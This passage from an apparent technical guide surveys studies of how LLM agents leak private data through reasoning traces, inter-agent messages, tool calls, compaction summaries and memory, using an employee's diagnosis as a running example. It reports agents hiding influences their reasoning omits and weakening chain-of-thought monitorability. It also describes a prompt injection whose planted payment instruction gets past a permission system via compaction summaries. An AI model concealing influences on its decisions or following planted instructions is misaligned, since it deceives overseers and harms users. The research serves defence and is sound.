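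In every model family, models acknowledged hints based on social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. This is a concern for the travel example, because an assistant that guesses what its manager would prefer is under something like social pressure. The comparison is loose. These studies added hints to questions and did not give agents medical files, so their percentages don't predict how often an agent would hide the influence of a private record. But they do show that a decision can be affected even when the trace is clean. The agents described earlier that avoided a provider because of a revoked preference, without ever saying so, are another example.

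The trace is still more useful to check than the answer. *Lie to Me* found that models often showed awareness of a hint in their reasoning and then didn't mention it to the user. But a trace can also mislead readers about when the model decided. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes another 2026 study, which examined models' internal activity and found that some had settled on an answer early and kept producing reasoning. The reasons at the end of such a trace may not have affected the choice.

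In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring reasoning alongside other safety methods. They warn that this monitoring misses some misbehavior and could become less useful if companies change how they develop models. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are already weakening.

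### Reading the trace after an incident

The company investigating the blocked email should first establish whether the provider returned the full reasoning, only a summary, or empty fields. A summary may omit the diagnosis even if the full reasoning mentions it. If the fields are empty, there is nothing to search, and the investigator should record the check as impossible instead of passed.

A search for "epilepsy" is also too narrow. When Green and colleagues tested agents on websites, their checker counted paraphrases as leaks, so "antihistamine" counted as revealing a medicine for itching. In Karin's case, the investigator would look for mentions of seizures, medication or neurologists, and for unexplained remarks about night flights or rest.

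Suppose the search shows that the assistant wrote at step 5 that Karin's condition makes a long trip risky. The company then knows that the trace contains the diagnosis and that the assistant counted it against Karin. That is enough reason to discard the recommendation and have the work redone without the file. It does not prove that the diagnosis changed the outcome, since an expired passport, for example, could have ruled Karin out anyway.

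If the search turns up nothing, the company can say that it found no copy of the diagnosis in the readable reasoning, but it can't yet say that the diagnosis had no effect on who goes to Osaka. Filtering the trace wouldn't help answer that either. A filter can keep the diagnosis off the manager's screen and out of the logs, but if it deletes the line from step 5 without keeping a restricted copy, it also destroys the best evidence that the recommendation needs redoing.

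## Checking tool arguments and messages between agents

The travel assistant's insurance search at step 8 or its message to the hotel-booking agent at step 9 can contain Karin's diagnosis even if its final answer and reasoning trace do not. Each of these texts has its own recipient, so the company has to check them separately.

*ToolMinimize* (2026) identifies free-text fields, such as queries, descriptions and notes, as the main route by which agents over-share in tool calls. A "special requests" box, for example, can hold a diagnosis that a date-only field would reject. When one agent delegates work to another, the message typically includes the whole conversation, even if the subtask needs only a small part of it. An agent booking a hotel needs names and dates but may also receive a personnel file. If several agents keep notes in a shared store, an item can spread further, because any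 agent with access can read it without being sent a message.

### AgentLeak's seven channels

El Yagoubi and colleagues built the AgentLeak benchmark to measure this. It divides the places where private data can appear into seven channels.

| Channel | In the travel example |
|---|---|
| Final output | The recommendation to the manager |
| Messages between agents | The request to the hotel agent |
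| Tool arguments | The flight settings, the blocked email and the insurance query |
| Tool results | The personnel file and the search results |
| Shared memory | Trip notes that both agents can read |
| Logs | The transcript on disk |
| Saved files | An itinerary or a booking form |

Each AgentLeak test scenario lists private fields, typically 29, and the fields that the task requires, typically three. Two experts in the relevant profession rated every field, and a field counted as required only if both thought the task probably or definitely required it. AgentLeak counts a leak when even one other private field, whether a phone number or a diagnosis, appears in a channel. The field can appear word for word or in a paraphrase that a judge model scores as close enough in meaning.

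Paraphrases made up 82% of the leaks the benchmark detected. On a labeled test set, fixed patterns for data such as card numbers found only 18% of the leaks, while the full method found 93%. Searching for the word "epilepsy" is therefore unreliable in messages between agents, as it is in reasoning traces.

### Clean answers with leaks behind them

The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran each scenario on five models and discarded 21 failed runs, which left 4,979 traces (records of one scenario on one model). Each trace covers the task twice, first with a single agent and then with a coordinator that delegates to a worker.

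| Where private data leaked | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory of the two agents | 46.7% |
| Any of the three two-agent channels | 68.9% |

With two agents instead of one, leakage in the final answers was more than a third lower, but the share of runs with a leak anywhere rose from 43.2% to 68.9%. In 2,076 traces (41.7%), the final output was clean but a message or the shared memory contained a leak. The paper describes this percentage as a share of violations, but it is a share of all traces. Checking only the final output would have missed about 60% of the traces that leaked anywhere.

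Agents over-shared in messages during ordinary work, so attacks do not explain the high leak rate there. Half the scenarios contained no attack, and messages leaked in 69.3% of those traces, slightly more than under the strongest attacks (66.3%). Rates varied far more by model, from 28.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large.

El Yagoubi and colleagues checked tool arguments only in a smaller sample of 100 scenarios per model. Agents sent private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of those scenarios, depending on the model. These leaks are often more serious than others because the recipient may be another company with its own logs.

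### Filtering messages as well as answers

El Yagoubi and colleagues tested existing defenses on a separate set of scenarios without attacks, chosen to provoke more disclosure. With no defense, 48% of final outputs and 31% of internal channels leaked. An output sanitizer cut leakage in final outputs to 1%, but internal leakage stayed at 31% because the sanitizer never received the internal messages. Instructing the agents to protect privacy reduced leakage to 19% in final outputs, but only to 29% in internal channels.

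They then built a prototype interceptor that applied the same redaction to messages between agents and to writes to shared memory, masking every private field that the recipient's channel did not require. Across 120 scenarios, internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and the agents' task success rate fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the added failures were in tasks where the agents legitimately needed to share data. In another 50 scenarios, a stricter rule that banned agents from sharing any sensitive data with each other reduced task success to between 35% and 65%.

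The interceptor used a list of the private fields in each scenario and information about which of them the task required. A company would have to supply both itself. The interceptor did not filter tool arguments, so it would not have stopped the insurance query.

### Whether internal sharing is a leak

All five models date from 2024, and current ones may behave differently. AgentLeak's definition of a leak would still be a problem with newer models. It includes any unnecessary sharing inside the system, even between two agents that the same company runs on the same servers. If both agents are allowed to see the data and nobody else can read their messages, no unauthorized person has learned anything. On that view, the 68.8% figure reflects unnecessary sharing more than harm.

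El Yagoubi and colleagues justify the count by pointing to data protection laws, including the European Union's, that require organizations to limit internal use of personal data to what is necessary. Extra copies also give an attacker who compromises one agent more to steal and may end up in logs that more people can read. But the researchers do not claim that their figures measure actual breaches of confidentiality.

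Many AgentLeak "leaks" are therefore exposures, not disclosures. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to ask who is entitled to what the receiving agent knows. The hotel agent is not entitled to Karin's diagnosis, so the message at step 9 discloses it. If the assistant had sent the same message to an agent that human resources uses to manage medical records, the company would have one more copy to clean up, but no disclosure.

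### More agents, more recipients

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) built this distinction into their measurements in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*. They ran each of 485 AgentLeak scenarios with the original two agents and then with teams of four to ten. The added agents had no permission to see the private field the researchers were tracking.

The share of scenarios with a leak somewhere stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but the recipients changed. The data reached an added agent in 34% to 39% of scenarios when one coordinator directed six workers, and in 50% to 52% when seven agents formed a hierarchy. With two agents the figure is zero by definition, because there is no added agent. A test that checks only whether anything leaked would rate all these systems about equally.

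The number of agents mattered less than these figures suggest. Teams of four, seven and ten agents of equal rank each passed the field to an added agent in about 45% of scenarios. The ranking of the arrangements also changed with other models and software, so the results do not show that hierarchies are always worse.

A shared store can spread data between agents. In some runs of the seven-agent hierarchy, the field could reach an added agent only through an intermediary. It reached that agent in 2.8% of such runs with AutoGen, a toolkit in which agents pass messages, and in 60.3% with LangGraph, which keeps a common state that later agents can read. Ogundoyin and Ikram think the difference arises because an AutoGen agent has to repeat the data at every stage, though they do not rule out other causes.

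They also compared eight toolkits using the same model and tasks. Leakage ranged from 0.3% with Google's Agent Development Kit to 43.4% with AutoGen. El Yagoubi and colleagues had found similar rates in all four toolkits they tested and concluded that the problem was systemic. The wider comparison gives companies a reason to measure leakage in their own systems before assuming it is low or high.

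Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely forwarded identifiers such as phone or account numbers to added agents (at most 3.7% of the time), but it forwarded criminal histories 63.6% of the time. A low average can therefore hide frequent leaks of information that people describe in sentences, such as diagnoses. When one agent asked another to confirm a specific private detail, the question or the reply disclosed it in 26% of turns, compared with less than 3% for every other kind of turn. If the hotel agent asks whether Karin's daytime flight has a medical reason, the assistant may say yes.

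### Evidence from newer models

In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) ran AgentLeak's attack scenarios on three newer models. They counted a case as a leak if private data got out through any of four channels, including messages and tool calls.

| Model | Leakage without a guard | Leakage with MAS-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 23.1% | 5.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 24.9% | 3.8% |
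| Grok-4.3 | 42.8% | 17.0% |

The unguarded rates are lower than those of the 2024 models, but the two experiments used different set-ups and covered different channels, so the difference may not be entirely due to the newer models.

MAS-Guard checks each agent's tool use and the messages between agents. The developer writes a charter for every agent that states its role, the message formats it accepts, and the topics and kinds of data that it must not send or receive. The system can let a message through, return it to the agent with feedback, ask a person to confirm it, or block it. On AgentLeak with GPT-5.6-Terra, fixed rules about who may contact whom and in what format reduced leakage only from 23.1% to 22.8%. When a separate model judged the messages against the charters, with no other check in place, leakage fell to 5.7%. The assistant is supposed to message the hotel agent, so a rule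 about permitted routes would pass the message at step 9, and only a check of its content could catch the diagnosis.

MAS-Guard appeared to interfere little with harmless tasks, but the test could hardly have shown a large drop, because agents using Muse-Glimmer-30B completed only 18.0% of AgentLeak's harmless tasks without the guard. With it, they completed 17.1%. If another company runs the hotel agent, MAS-Guard can inspect the messages to and from that agent but not what the agent does with them. MAS-Guard also lets a message through if the check exceeds the developer's time limit.

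### When ordinary tasks do not leak

A third experiment produced contrasting results. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small tool-using workflow on five models, with prompts designed to draw private data into the tool arguments or into a tool result that the agent then repeated. The arguments leaked at least one private item in 27% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model. When the researchers removed the extraction instructions but kept the task, the rate fell to 0% to 2.7% for arguments and 0% to 6.7% for repeated results.

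This result differs from AgentLeak's, where agents over-shared without any attack, but the experiments also had different setups. Huang and colleagues used five stored items and a simple task, while AgentLeak gave agents dozens of private fields, most of them irrelevant, and had them hand work to each other. An agent has fewer opportunities to over-share when it has less information and doesn't need to brief another agent. The travel assistant is closer to AgentLeak's agents, but neither set of rates can replace a test of the assistant itself.

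Huang and colleagues also had people read 200 outputs. The readers found usable private information in 100 of them, including 12 that an exact-match search had missed.

### Requests that leave before the agent needs them

To save time, some programs predict which tools an agent will need and call them before the model has decided. If the model chooses differently, the program discards the results. In *Ghost Tool Calls*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) point out that the recipient has already received the request. In their example, a user asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. The program searches for tenancy law, free apartments, eviction and loan rates, but uses only the results on tenancy law. The user sees a legal answer, while outside companies hold records suggesting that the user may be facing eviction and short of money.

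To measure the effect, Mohammadi and colleagues gave another model the requests a provider would see and asked it to pick the sensitive subject from a list of 30. The agent ended up following the same plan in every condition.

| How the program handled early calls | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Made none | 44% |
| Made them without restriction | 97% |
| Deleted unused calls from its records afterwards | 97% |
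| Allowed only tools that read and change nothing | 97% |
| Allowed only tools on an approved list | 97% |
| Replaced sensitive wording before sending | 53% |
| Used a local substitute for the outside tool | 42% |

Neither the read-only rule nor the approved list helps, because a search engine can satisfy both and still receive the query. The 44% in the first row comes entirely from calls that the agent needed, so removing unneeded calls would not lower it.

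In a larger test with 150 tasks and 150 possible subjects, unrestricted early calls led to correct guesses 10.4% of the time. Replacing sensitive wording reduced this to 2.9%, and using local substitutes reduced it to zero. A conventional filter for personal data made no significant difference because it was applied only to free text before sending, not to the structured arguments or the service addresses. The tasks were artificial. The prototype's rules were also poor at recognizing sensitive arguments, so a company would need a better classifier to get the same protection.

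Developers can also hold an early call until the agent commits to it, or disable early calls. In these tests, early calls saved only 5% to 12% of the typical running time, so giving up that saving is reasonable when an assistant has just opened a medical record.

An investigator needs a record of the calls the program sent, because a record of the calls the agent used may omit the discarded ones. These records are sensitive too, since an observer who saw only the program's own log, with shortened arguments, guessed the subject almost as often (24%) as one who saw everything the provider received (26%).

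### Deciding what each recipient may see

A filter that covers every path still needs a rule for what to remove. On 405 scenarios, Ogundoyin and Ikram compared blanket redaction, which removed every private value a detector found, with their own system, RECONS, which first checked whether the recipient was allowed to have the value. Both left similar shares of forbidden values readable (28.3% and 29.3%), but RECONS preserved 94.1% of the permitted values, while blanket redaction preserved only 20.5%.

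Much of that advantage came from having a list of permitted fields at all. When the researchers replaced RECONS's lookup with a fixed list that ignored the recipient, 29.8% of forbidden values remained readable and every permitted value survived. The comparison is also rough, since only 10 of the scenarios contained anything the agents were allowed to share.

The larger weakness was detection. RECONS's detector had never flagged 95.5% of the forbidden values that the system let through. Before tuning, the detector found 85% of items such as account numbers and dates of birth in messages between agents, but only 39% of those in tool arguments. A filter that works well on email text may not work on the fields of a search or booking request. A defense that tracks private data with taint labels, instead of trying to recognize it, let none through in Kachuee and colleagues' AgentLeak tests.

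### Listing and filtering every outgoing path

AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information* recommends applying the same filter to replies to users, messages between agents, memory writes and audit logs. The list doesn't include tool arguments, so the travel company would have to add them. This advice and the experiments above suggest the following procedure.

1. **List the paths from the code and settings.** A transcript shows only the paths that one run happened to use. Include every tool and each of its arguments, every agent that can receive a message, shared stores, saved files, logs, retries and early calls. Next to each, write down who can read what arrives there, including outside companies.

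2. **Write down what each recipient needs.** The hotel agent needs names, dates and a budget. The insurer's search page needs a destination and a length of stay. Everything else is forbidden by default.

3. **Narrow the path before filtering it.** Replace free-text boxes with fixed fields where possible, and have the program build each delegation message from the permitted fields instead of forwarding the conversation.

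4. **Check every item before it leaves.** AWS suggests masking most kinds of personal data and blocking credentials such as passwords and private keys. The filter should read structured arguments as well as prose, and look for paraphrases as well as exact words. If a check fails or runs out of time, the program should hold anything bound for an outside company.

5. **Stop early calls to outside tools once the agent has read a sensitive item.** The program can still make them after the agent commits to using the result.

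6. **Test with an invented secret.** Put a made-up diagnosis in a test employee's file, run the whole task, and search every path on the list for the diagnosis and for hints of it. Repeat the test after changing the model or the toolkit.

7. **Log each decision without the secret itself.** AWS advises recording the type of data, the action taken and the destination, with an alarm if detections rise. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026), which tested what models can infer about people from their tool calls, supports keeping such records for a shorter time and limiting anyone's ability to link them across services.

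After an incident, the investigator goes through the same list, starting at the step where the agent read the item. For Karin, that means every request and message the program sent from step 4 onward, including any that it later discarded.

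## Checking summaries and long-term memory

The travel assistant's summary from step 10 and its trip note from step 11 may both contain a paraphrase of Karin's diagnosis. By then the personnel file and the blocked email may no longer be in the context, so an investigator may not find them there.

### How compaction rewrites a session

Programs shorten an agent's history in two ways, which Tirmazi and colleagues call selection and generation. Selection keeps some of the original items and drops the rest. For example, the coding agent OpenCode can delete the output of old tool calls. Generation uses a model to write new text, as Codex does when it has the model summarize the whole conversation. Many products combine the two. Searching for the original words works reasonably well after selection but can fail after generation, because the model may have reworded what it kept.

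The prompts for these summaries call for detail. As of May 2026, the default prompt in Anthropic's *Compaction* instructs the model to write down "anything that would be helpful" for continuing the task. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) extracted eight compaction prompts from Claude Code and found that all of them called for details such as exact names and numbers. A model that follows such a prompt will probably include a diagnosis that seems relevant to the trip. Anthropic lets developers write their own prompt, but it replaces the default completely, so a company that supplies only the sentence "leave out medical information" would lose the instructions to record what the model needs to continue the task.

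The label on the summary matters too. A program sends the conversation to the model as a list of messages, each labeled as coming from the user, the assistant or a tool. Claude Code inserts its summary as a user message, and so does Codex when it compacts the conversation on the user's machine. Fei and colleagues found the same in the code of eight other programs, including Gemini CLI and LangChain. Text that the model composed from files, web pages and its own drafts is therefore labeled as coming from the user.

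OpenAI's hosted compaction can return some of the original messages along with its encrypted summary. OpenAI tells developers who use its separate compaction service to pass on the whole result, so a company that follows this advice has to remove the diagnosis before compaction. Anthropic's version also lets the company do this after compaction. The company's program can either request the summary itself or pause after an automatic compaction, then check the result before the agent continues.

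An item that compaction drops can also come back from the stored full history. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that selects from that history again for each user request. It favors passages that the model relied on before and passages that share distinctive terms with the new request. If the travel company used this method, a later question about Karin could return the personnel file to the context, even if someone had deleted it from the current context, because the program would select from the stored history.

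Compaction can also prompt the agent to write to long-term memory. UK AISI's *Compaction*, a guide to the institute's testing toolkit Inspect, describes a default setting that warns a model with a memory tool to save content to memory before compaction. This protects useful work, but it can also lead the model to copy a sensitive item into memory that later sessions read, simply because the context is full.

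### Facts that outlast their restrictions

A summary can keep a fact but omit the rule about who may use it. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) studies this in the summaries that agents write when they hand work to each other. Its experiments involve no attacker, and the sensitive fact comes with a statement of how the agents may use it. A leak occurs when a summary includes the fact without that statement, because the next agent treats the fact as ordinary shared information. The paper also cites a real case in which summaries by Slack's AI feature exposed content from private channels.

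Karin's file might be headed "Human resources only". If the summary reads "Karin Holt has epilepsy, so look for daytime flights", the model that continues the task receives her diagnosis without the rule that the travel desk may not see it. The company would be better off with a summary that either kept both the diagnosis and the restriction or left both out.

A summary can also reveal a diagnosis through details that don't name it. Suppose the summary contains three reminders about Karin: avoid overnight flights, check Japan's rules on importing prescription medicine, and choose a hotel near a hospital with a neurology department. None of them mentions epilepsy, but a reader who sees all three could guess it. A filter that checks each sentence separately would probably pass them all.

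Summaries lose a great deal of information. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that the summary would be used only to answer whether a given item was on the list. Answers based on the summary were close to random guesses. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that summarizing memory also partly protects planted secrets. With Gemma 3 12B, an attacker recovered the secret about 83% of the time from raw memory in one setting and about 27% from one-sentence summaries. With GPT-4o mini, one-sentence summaries reduced recovery to about 2%.

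A company can't rely on summaries to drop sensitive details, because the model chooses what to keep and is likely to keep a detail that explains a decision. Further work in the same session may not remove the detail either. Fei and colleagues added up to 64 unrelated tool calls to sessions in which the agent had read a planted account number. With Claude Code's default prompt, the summaries kept the number about as often as they did without the added calls, or more often.

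### A refused transfer recorded as unfinished work

Fei and colleagues studied what happens when other software relies on a summary. They focused on Progent, a permission system that limits what an agent can do even if planted text misleads the model. Progent uses a model to turn the user's request into a list of permitted tool calls, with limits on details such as the recipient of a payment, and blocks every other call.

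In the leading example, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. One of the transactions contains planted instructions to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the transfer because answering a question about spending doesn't require a payment. The session is then compacted, and the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. When the user makes their next request, Progent treats the summary as part of that request and writes a new policy that permits one transfer, to the attacker's account.

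The error was to treat the model's summary of the session as the user's own request. The summary itself was accurate, since someone had tried to make a transfer during the session, and Progent correctly enforced the policy it had written.

The researchers recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex. In every one, the product inserted the summary as the latest user message. These figures measure where the summaries were placed, not how often attacks succeeded. The Codex compactions came from 51 sessions that the researchers had set to compact unusually often.

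To test whether the summary's position caused the problem, they presented the same summary as either a user message or a tool result. As a user message, it led Progent to grant new permissions in 21 of 30 banking episodes and to name the attacker's account in 16. As a tool result, it changed nothing in 28 episodes. In a broader test, after compaction, attacks that Progent had previously blocked succeeded in 31 of 100 cases, compared with 33 of 100 for an agent with no permission system.

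By default, Progent writes its policy once, at the start of a session, so a later summary can't alter it. The researchers had it write a new policy for each request because the fixed one was too restrictive to be useful. With a fixed policy, the agent completed the user's second task in 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 with a new policy for each request. The results therefore apply to permission systems that update their policy during a conversation.

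### When the user has already named the right account

In the next experiment, the permission system had everything it needed to decide correctly. The user told the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. An attacker had planted a different account number in the notice. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent.

When GPT-4o wrote the policy from the summary, the policy allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases, compared with 59% for GPT-5.5. When either model worked from the user's own messages instead, the policy never allowed the payment. The summary had recorded both account numbers side by side, and the policy writer often accepted both. In a follow-up, a newer agent completed the attacker's transfer in 33 of 80 episodes under the policies based on summaries.

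When the attacker's planted text gave the agent an instruction, the two newer summarizers flagged it as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the account number. They mostly passed the text on without a warning when it looked like ordinary data.

Fei and colleagues prove that better wording can't fully solve this. Take any permission system that sees only text, with nothing to show who wrote which part. Let p_L be the probability that it allows a payment to an account in a genuine record, and p_A the probability that it allows one to an account in a forged record. Then

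p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

where P_L and P_A are the distributions of the text the system reads in the genuine and forged cases. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. If an attacker imitates genuine records perfectly, the right-hand side is 0 and the system must accept forged records exactly as often as genuine ones. An instruction aimed at the model is easier to catch because genuine rent notices don't contain one.

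In summaries written after a block, words such as "blocked" or "declined" were a weak warning. When a summary described the account that way but didn't call the text malicious or suspicious, the policy still named the account in 58 of 137 cases. When the summary also included an explicit warning, the policy named the account in none of 65 cases.

Removing the account number from the summary wasn't enough to stop the attack. Some summaries omitted the number but still described a payment, and the policy then permitted transfers without specifying a recipient. The researchers reran the agent in 80 such episodes, and in 26 of them it reread the planted text at its source, found the number and completed the attacker's transfer. A company that cleans the summary therefore also has to block the original source and check whether the summary still describes a task that only the planted text called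 for.

The same confusion can occur without an attacker. Fei and colleagues cite a Codex user's report from August 2026 that a summary had presented the assistant's own plan as one the user had authorized. In the travel example, the summary might list "tell the travel desk about Karin's condition" as an outstanding task. The assistant could then write a second email, worded differently enough to pass the filter.

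### Keeping the user's words separate

As a remedy, Fei and colleagues propose that the agent continue to read the summary while the permission system read only the user's own messages, copied word for word.

The program attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives. At compaction, it copies all the tagged messages in order and signs the list. Before the permission system writes a policy, a gate checks that every message is genuine, that the order is right and that none is missing, since a missing message might be a cancellation. If any check fails, the agent gets no permissions for that request.

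In 40 attacked episodes, seven of the attacker's actions succeeded without the gate, and none succeeded with it while the agent was reading the summary. The gate did not reduce the number of tasks the agent completed, and its checks took less than half a millisecond per request. When the agent worked from the user's messages alone, one attack succeeded, compared with two in the original sessions before compaction. The gate can't help when the user leaves the choice open, for example by asking the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives.

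OpenAI has adopted a simpler version of the idea in Guardian, a Codex reviewer that checks actions with side effects against what the user authorized. Since October 15, 2026, Guardian has attributed compaction summaries to the assistant instead of the user. When the researchers tampered with the summaries in saved sessions to make an attacker's payment look authorized, the older version approved 5 of 33 payments and the newer one approved none. Their own filter, built on the same principle, could be fooled by records that had passed through a file the agent could edit. The signed list prevents this, so it is worth the extra work for agents that resume old sessions or load their own notes.

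Fei and colleagues tested the gate on replayed sessions and have not yet built it into a commercial product. The gate protects only permissions. The planted text stays in the summary, as a diagnosis would, and can still influence choices that need no permission, such as which hotel to recommend.

### Deleting the source but not the summary

Suppose the company deletes the personnel file from the assistant's memory but leaves the trip note the assistant wrote after reading it. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this situation. They told an agent a made-up private code, let the program summarize its memory, deleted the original message, and then asked the agent for the code. For each test, they also ran an otherwise identical agent that had never received the code, to rule out guessing.

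The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and two sets of 200 invented users. When asked a single direct question, the agent recovered the code in 68% of cases in the first set and 64% in the second, which used unfamiliar wording. Agents that had never received the code recovered it in 0 of 200 cases in each set. When the program stored only the original messages, without a summary, the agent recovered nothing after deletion.

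The summary in this experiment was the text of the stored messages joined together, so it was certain to contain the code. The test measured whether the model would output it. A summary written by a model might omit the code, so 68% is not an estimate of how often deletion fails in practice. The result does show that correctly deleting the source does not protect the code if a derived record survives.

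The researchers also tested whether the agent needed a complete copy of a code. They split each code into a region, a word and a number, stored the parts in separate records, and gave the model a rule for joining them. Although no complete code remained in the model's context, three small models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. Qwen did better with the separate parts than with a full copy. In the main experiment, Qwen reconstructed none of the codes that had been divided between records, but that experiment had not supplied all the parts together with a rule for joining them.

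The three reminders might be enough for a model to infer Karin's condition without being given a rule, because current models can already link a neurologist and daytime flights to particular conditions.

When the researchers deleted the number, no model could reconstruct the whole code, but the other two parts still appeared in 66% to 100% of replies. A test that counts only complete recoveries would have given these agents a perfect score. Partial leaks also matter, because revealing just one detail from a medical record, such as an employee's neurological condition, is already a disclosure.

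### Tracking what each summary was based on

In one measure that Saleh and colleagues tested, the program kept a list of the source records behind each summary. When someone deleted a record, the program also deleted every summary based on it, then rebuilt those summaries from the remaining records. This reduced recovery to zero in every setting where they tested it, for both the divided and the complete codes.

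It worked because the list was complete. The benchmark's program created every summary by a fixed rule, so the sources of each one were always known. A real agent may write a note after reading ten files without recording which of them influenced it. The safest approach is then to treat the note as based on everything in the context at the time, which means discarding and rebuilding more than necessary. Rebuilding the state of a running session raises further problems, which a later section covers.

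The researchers also tested a filter that stops an agent from writing a deleted code back into memory. It compared each proposed entry with a protected fingerprint of the code and blocked only exact matches. The filter worked as intended, but the agent could still recover the code from the old summary, both immediately and in later sessions. Changing the code's capitalization or spacing would also have got it past the filter.

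Blocking new entries still helps somewhat. In cases where Qwen had recovered a code, letting it save the code again raised recall in a later session from 64 of 76 to 76 of 76 in one set of users, and from 58 of 75 to 69 of 75 in the other. Saving the code again had no consistent effect for the other two models, Mistral and Phi-3.

### A scoring format that hid disclosures

A scoring error made some early results for Mistral and Phi-3 look much better than they were. The instructions were to put the answer in one part of a structured reply, but the scoring program checked a different part, so it recorded that neither model had recovered a single code. In one set of 104 cases, the replies contained the code 77 times for Mistral and 78 times for Phi-3. After the researchers made the instructions and the scoring program match, the official recovery rates were 72% for Mistral and 75% for Phi-3.

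The models had disclosed the codes all along. Any company that automates such a test should keep the raw replies and search them for the item. It should also include at least one case in which the agent is known to have the item and is expected to reveal it, because a result of zero there would show that the test is broken.

Simple tests were enough, since 3,081 of the 3,088 successful recoveries across several questioning strategies came on the first question. This may not hold for agents trained to guard private data, because the models tested were small and were not instructed to keep the codes secret. The benchmark also did not include natural-language secrets, such as a diagnosis, or summaries written by a model.

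### How remembered details draw out more

The codes in AfterDeleteBench stayed the same between sessions, but in ordinary use, what an agent remembers also affects what people tell it. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated 300 users, who each had 80 sessions with a support agent. They based each user on one respondent to a US census survey and gave the user 24 of that person's attributes, including age, income, disability and citizenship. A model played each user and made everyday requests. The agent's instructions did not encourage it to collect personal information.

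In all the experiments, the program wrote a summary after every session, but the agent could read the earlier summaries in only half of them. The researchers then had a model infer the user's attributes from the accumulated summaries. With all four support models, the summaries eventually revealed more about the user when the agent had been able to read them, and the gap generally grew over the sessions. The agent's replies were also better when it could read the summaries, especially at following on from earlier conversations.

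Users revealed more about themselves when the agent had memory because of how it used what it remembered. They revealed specific attributes equally often in their opening messages with and without memory. In later messages, after the agent had replied, they did so 18.5% of the time with memory and 12.1% without. With memory, 38% of the agent's responses brought in a personal detail from an earlier session. In one simulated conversation, a user mentions changing shifts. In a later session, the agent assumes the user does shift work, and the user confirms it and adds a detail, which goes into the next summary.

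To measure how much this process reinforces itself, the researchers removed every mention of a randomly chosen group of attributes from the agent's replies for ten sessions. Users then disclosed those attributes less often. The reduction was about twice what the effect on the next message alone would predict, because each mention had also made later mentions more likely.

Users had no good way to stop it. Correcting a wrong detail reveals the right one, and leaving it uncorrected lets it stay in the record as fact. Refusing to answer can also be revealing. When the researchers prevented users from stating their attributes, those with a disability declined to discuss the subject 12 percentage points more often than those without one. After a refusal, the model that inferred attributes was more likely to guess that the user had a disability, whether or not they did.

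### Changing the replies instead of filtering the users

Kaneko and colleagues compared several remedies. The most effective was adding a short instruction that told the agent not to state, assume or ask the user to confirm a personal attribute unless the user had raised it. This reduced leakage to about the level of an agent without memory. The replies remained just as helpful and kept most of their improved continuity.

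Filtering what users said worked less well. A strict filter that rejected any message from which a model could narrow down an attribute reduced leakage, but it also removed the details that made memory useful, and reply quality fell to about the level without memory. Rewriting users' messages to make them anonymous had a similar drawback. Anonymizing the summaries before storage preserved most of the helpfulness but lost most of the continuity. A milder filter that rejected only direct statements let the cycle continue, because the agent could still guess from a hint, and when the user didn't object, the guess went into the record.

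The instruction worked better because it acted on the agent's replies, where the cycle started, and left the useful information in place. The researchers tested it on only two of the four support models, both open. The simulated users may also behave differently from people. In a pilot, all eight human participants revealed more attributes with memory on, but eight people are too few to establish how large the effect is.

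The result applies to new disclosures by users. Attributes already in memory remain, and an agent that never mentions Karin's diagnosis may still use it to choose someone else for Osaka. The instruction could make this use harder to detect, because it removes the remarks that would have alerted an investigator. Kaneko and colleagues measured what the record revealed and how good the replies were, so their study can't show whether decisions changed.

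### Comparing the three settings

| | Fei and colleagues | Saleh and colleagues | Kaneko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive item | An account number planted by an attacker | A made-up private code | 24 attributes of a simulated user |
| Where it survived | A summary within one session | A summary in long-term memory | Summaries of up to 80 sessions |
| What went wrong | A permission system allowed a payment to the attacker | The agent revealed a code whose source was gone | Users revealed more over time |
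| What worked | Basing permissions on the user's own messages | Removing or rebuilding every summary based on the source | Telling the agent not to state or assume attributes |
| What that leaves in place | The planted text in the agent's context | Any copy the program failed to track | Everything already in memory |

The percentages in these studies aren't comparable because each study measures a different event, in a set-up designed to provoke it. The remedies aren't interchangeable either. Basing permissions on the user's messages would not stop the assistant from revealing Karin's diagnosis, because revealing it needs no special permission. Rebuilding the summaries would remove the diagnosis only from the records the company knows about. An instruction about replies would keep the assistant from raising the subject with Karin or the manager, but the note from step 11 would stay in memory.

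To get a private record out of the system, the company should prioritize rebuilding, the only one of the three that removes anything. For planted text, it should also separate the user's words from the summary, since it may not discover the planted text until after several compactions.

### Inspecting the assistant's summary and note

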